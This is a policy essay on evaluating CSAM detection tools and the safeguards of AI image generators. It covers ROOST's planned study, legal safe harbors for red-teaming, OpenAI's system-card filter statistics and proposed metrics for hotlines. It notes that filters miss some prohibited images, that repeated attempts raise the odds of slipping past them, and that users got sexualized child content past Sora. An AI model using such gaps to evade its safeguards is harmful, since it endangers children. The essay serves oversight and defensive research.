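Outsiders have also evaluated such tools before. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention and Detection Tools* (Peersman, Tomas Llanos and colleagues, 2023) assessed five prototypes that the British government had funded for encrypted messaging services, not the commercial classifiers that platforms rely on. REPHRAIN, the research centre behind that evaluation, has since found that existing tools often do worse for victims from under-represented backgrounds, according to Safe Online's *REPHRAIN Centre,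 University of Bristol*. The centre largely blames training data with too little variety. That explanation makes it more likely that OpenAI's racial gap is an industry-wide problem. UNSW's *Detecting AI-Generated Child Abuse Material* describes an Australian project to evaluate algorithms that detect synthetic images. Its organizers consider existing tools either ineffective or unproven in real use.

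On 10 November 2026, six days before OpenAI's release, ROOST announced research on the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. Rebecca Portnoff, ROOST's first scientific fellow, leads the work, which will assess gaps in performance and produce a practical guide to evaluating tools. ROOST's summary gives no method, timetable or results. Platforms could finally compare products if Portnoff's team can have the classifiers tested on real abuse images at an organisation allowed to hold them. A guide based on the makers' own results and customer interviews could still help buyers, but it wouldn't show which classifier misses the fewest abuse images.

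Portnoff knows these tools unusually well because she has helped build them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff* lists her as a trustee and as a vice president at Thorn, where her team develops detection products. OpenAI and Google are among ROOST's founders, so the study has links to three of the main makers whose tools it would need to cover. Excluding everyone with such links might leave nobody qualified. ROOST could instead publish its method before it has results and let an unconnected university team do the analysis.

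### Testing whether a model can produce abuse images

The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* suggests red teaming a model before release and again when the model or product changes materially. A tester who gets past the safeguards against CSAM may create an illegal image, and OpenAI has pointed out that US law makes no exception for such testing.

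Pfefferkorn explains in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the US Constitution protects wholly virtual images unless they are obscene, but does not protect images of real children. This distinction does little to help testers, who can't know before an image appears whether it will resemble a real child or whether a prosecutor will consider it obscene.

Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbor, a law that would let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She repeated the call in the *New York Times* after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced sexualized images of women and children in early 2026. According to Newser, she compared the situation to computer security, where the Justice Department began to protect good-faith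 researchers in 2022, after major Russian hacks. But that protection was a charging policy, which a later administration can withdraw and which doesn't bind state prosecutors, so a statute would be safer for testers.

OpenAI asked for similar protection in its April Blueprint. It wants safe harbors in state law, and clear federal protection for good-faith testing of image models, with the Justice Department involved. Negligent or reckless conduct would get no protection. The Blueprint presents the state safe harbor mainly as help for providers. A law that followed it closely might therefore let OpenAI test its own models but leave a university researcher at risk of prosecution for testing them.

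A safe harbor also doesn't require anyone to run tests. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, supports Pfefferkorn's proposal but expresses doubt that xAI is much interested in making its model safer.

Britain has chosen to authorize particular testers. In November 2025 the government proposed, as part of its Crime and Policing Bill, letting ministers permit AI developers and child-protection organizations to check whether models can produce CSAM. Authorized testers could be independent of the model's maker and would know in advance that they were acting legally. In its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation offers to help audit models before and after launch.

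The British scheme protects testers only once ministers have made the detailed rules and named the testers, and it is unclear how far ministers have got. As first proposed, the scheme didn't require companies to submit their models, so an authorized tester might be able to test only what the public can already use.

### What is known about OpenAI's own models

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes the safeguards on the company's image generator. One set of filters checks the user's request before generation starts. Another checks uploaded pictures, as well as the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the safeguards with prompts designed to produce prohibited images and used an automated grader to judge whether the results broke the rules. The model also has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons about a request before generating the image.

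| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prohibited images that the filters caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Prohibited images that the filters missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed images per 1,000 generated | 8.7 | 8.4 |

In thinking mode, the model produced far fewer prohibited images, but the filters missed a larger share of them, so about as many got through per 1,000. Ordinary users rarely send such prompts, so the rate in everyday use should be much lower.

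These figures combine sexual content, violence and every other category that OpenAI tracks, so none of them measures child safety separately. If only a few of the prompts concerned children, the filters could have failed on most of those without changing the totals much. OpenAI says it runs several evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but the card does not include their results.

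OpenAI could lawfully publish at least one such result. It could disconnect the image generator, send written requests for abuse images to the first set of filters, and report how many the filters block. System cards for several of its text models already include tests on sexual content involving minors. OpenAI would also need to report how well it detects repeated attempts. If the first filters blocked 99 percent of requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one request past them, although the later filters might still stop the image.

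Some of the evidence of misuse comes from OpenAI, which has described users uploading CSAM or trying to get ChatGPT to engage in sexual role-play about minors. In December 2025, WIRED reported on fake toy advertisements made with the video model Sora 2 that showed realistic AI-generated children with sexually suggestive products. OpenAI said it had banned several accounts. The videos show that people got sexualized content involving children past the safeguards, but they do not show that Sora produced CSAM.

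The best-known official inquiries and lawsuits concern children's interactions with chatbots rather than CSAM. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* describes Federal Trade Commission probes into how seven companies' products interact with children, and lawsuits by parents whose children died by suicide or harmed themselves after talking to chatbots. OpenAI has faced both, but outsiders can learn little about its image models from them. A lawsuit over CSAM might reveal more, since a US court can order a company to hand over internal test results. However, the possibility of such an order also gives companies a reason not to write down their failures.

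OpenAI responds to doubts about its models by saying that it has several layers of protection, bans and reports offenders, and can't lawfully run the most direct test. The legal point is fair, but it doesn't explain why the company gives no refusal rate for image requests. OpenAI's published totals also don't separate users' uploads, blocked requests and abuse images made by its own models. The number of abuse images its models made would be the most direct evidence of how often the safeguards fail.

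Hotlines could help count the CSAM that comes from OpenAI's products. OpenAI puts an invisible watermark in pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0 and has internal software that helps it recognize images its products made. If it gave the IWF and NCMEC access to that software, they could check the AI-generated CSAM they find and publish how much of it came from OpenAI. The count would leave out pictures whose watermark had not survived, but it would include ones that OpenAI's filters had missed.

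### Better numbers than reports and bans

Organizations in this field mostly publish counts of their own activity. Thorn's *2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists about 1.1 trillion files processed between January and June and about 1.4 million suspected CSAM files found, or one in 784,000. Thorn cautions that such numbers show the scale of its work but "do not capture everything". Readers cannot tell from these figures how many abuse files its tools missed.

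Reports to NCMEC have the same weakness, and a company can also file more of them by reporting carelessly. Ban counts are no better, because they can rise when a company catches more offenders, makes more mistakes or repeatedly bans the same offenders as they open new accounts.

Other measures would tell outsiders more, though each has a weakness.

| Measure | Who could collect it | Main weakness |
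|---|---|---|
| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate on hidden images | NCMEC, the IWF or a government body | Test images may resemble one maker's training data |
| Share of a company's reports that police can use | NCMEC and police forces | A company can improve it by reporting only obvious cases |
| Repeat attempts after a warning | OpenAI, with outside researchers | People who move to another service look like successes |
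| Share of warnings that go to innocent users | Independent reviewers with access to flagged chats | Reviewers would read private conversations |

NCMEC could start on the second measure fairly easily. It already distinguishes referrals, which contain enough information for the police to act on, from informational reports. It could publish the share of each company's reports that are referrals, next to the total number of reports so that a company couldn't hide a fall in reporting. Only the police know what happens afterwards. Pfefferkorn recommends in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that police work with outside researchers to show how many reports they investigate, how many lead to prosecutions and where cases get stuck. Prosecutions depend heavily on police budgets, so researchers should compare the outcomes of different companies' reports within the same police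 force. They should also count the children whom police identify, since a report can lead police to a child without ending in a trial.

OpenAI could study repeat attempts with a randomized trial that still warns everyone but gives some people a 24-hour pause and others a three-day pause. If the longer pause reduced the share who try again within a month from 30 percent to 25 percent, OpenAI would need about 1,250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. University researchers could publish the plan in advance and receive only the totals, so they wouldn't need to read any chats. OpenAI would need help from other AI companies to learn how many people had moved elsewhere.

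Mistaken warnings are harder to count because somebody has to read the conversations. OpenAI could remove names and let a few independent specialists, including people who work with survivors, judge a random sample. With 400 conversations, they could estimate the share of mistaken warnings to within about five percentage points.
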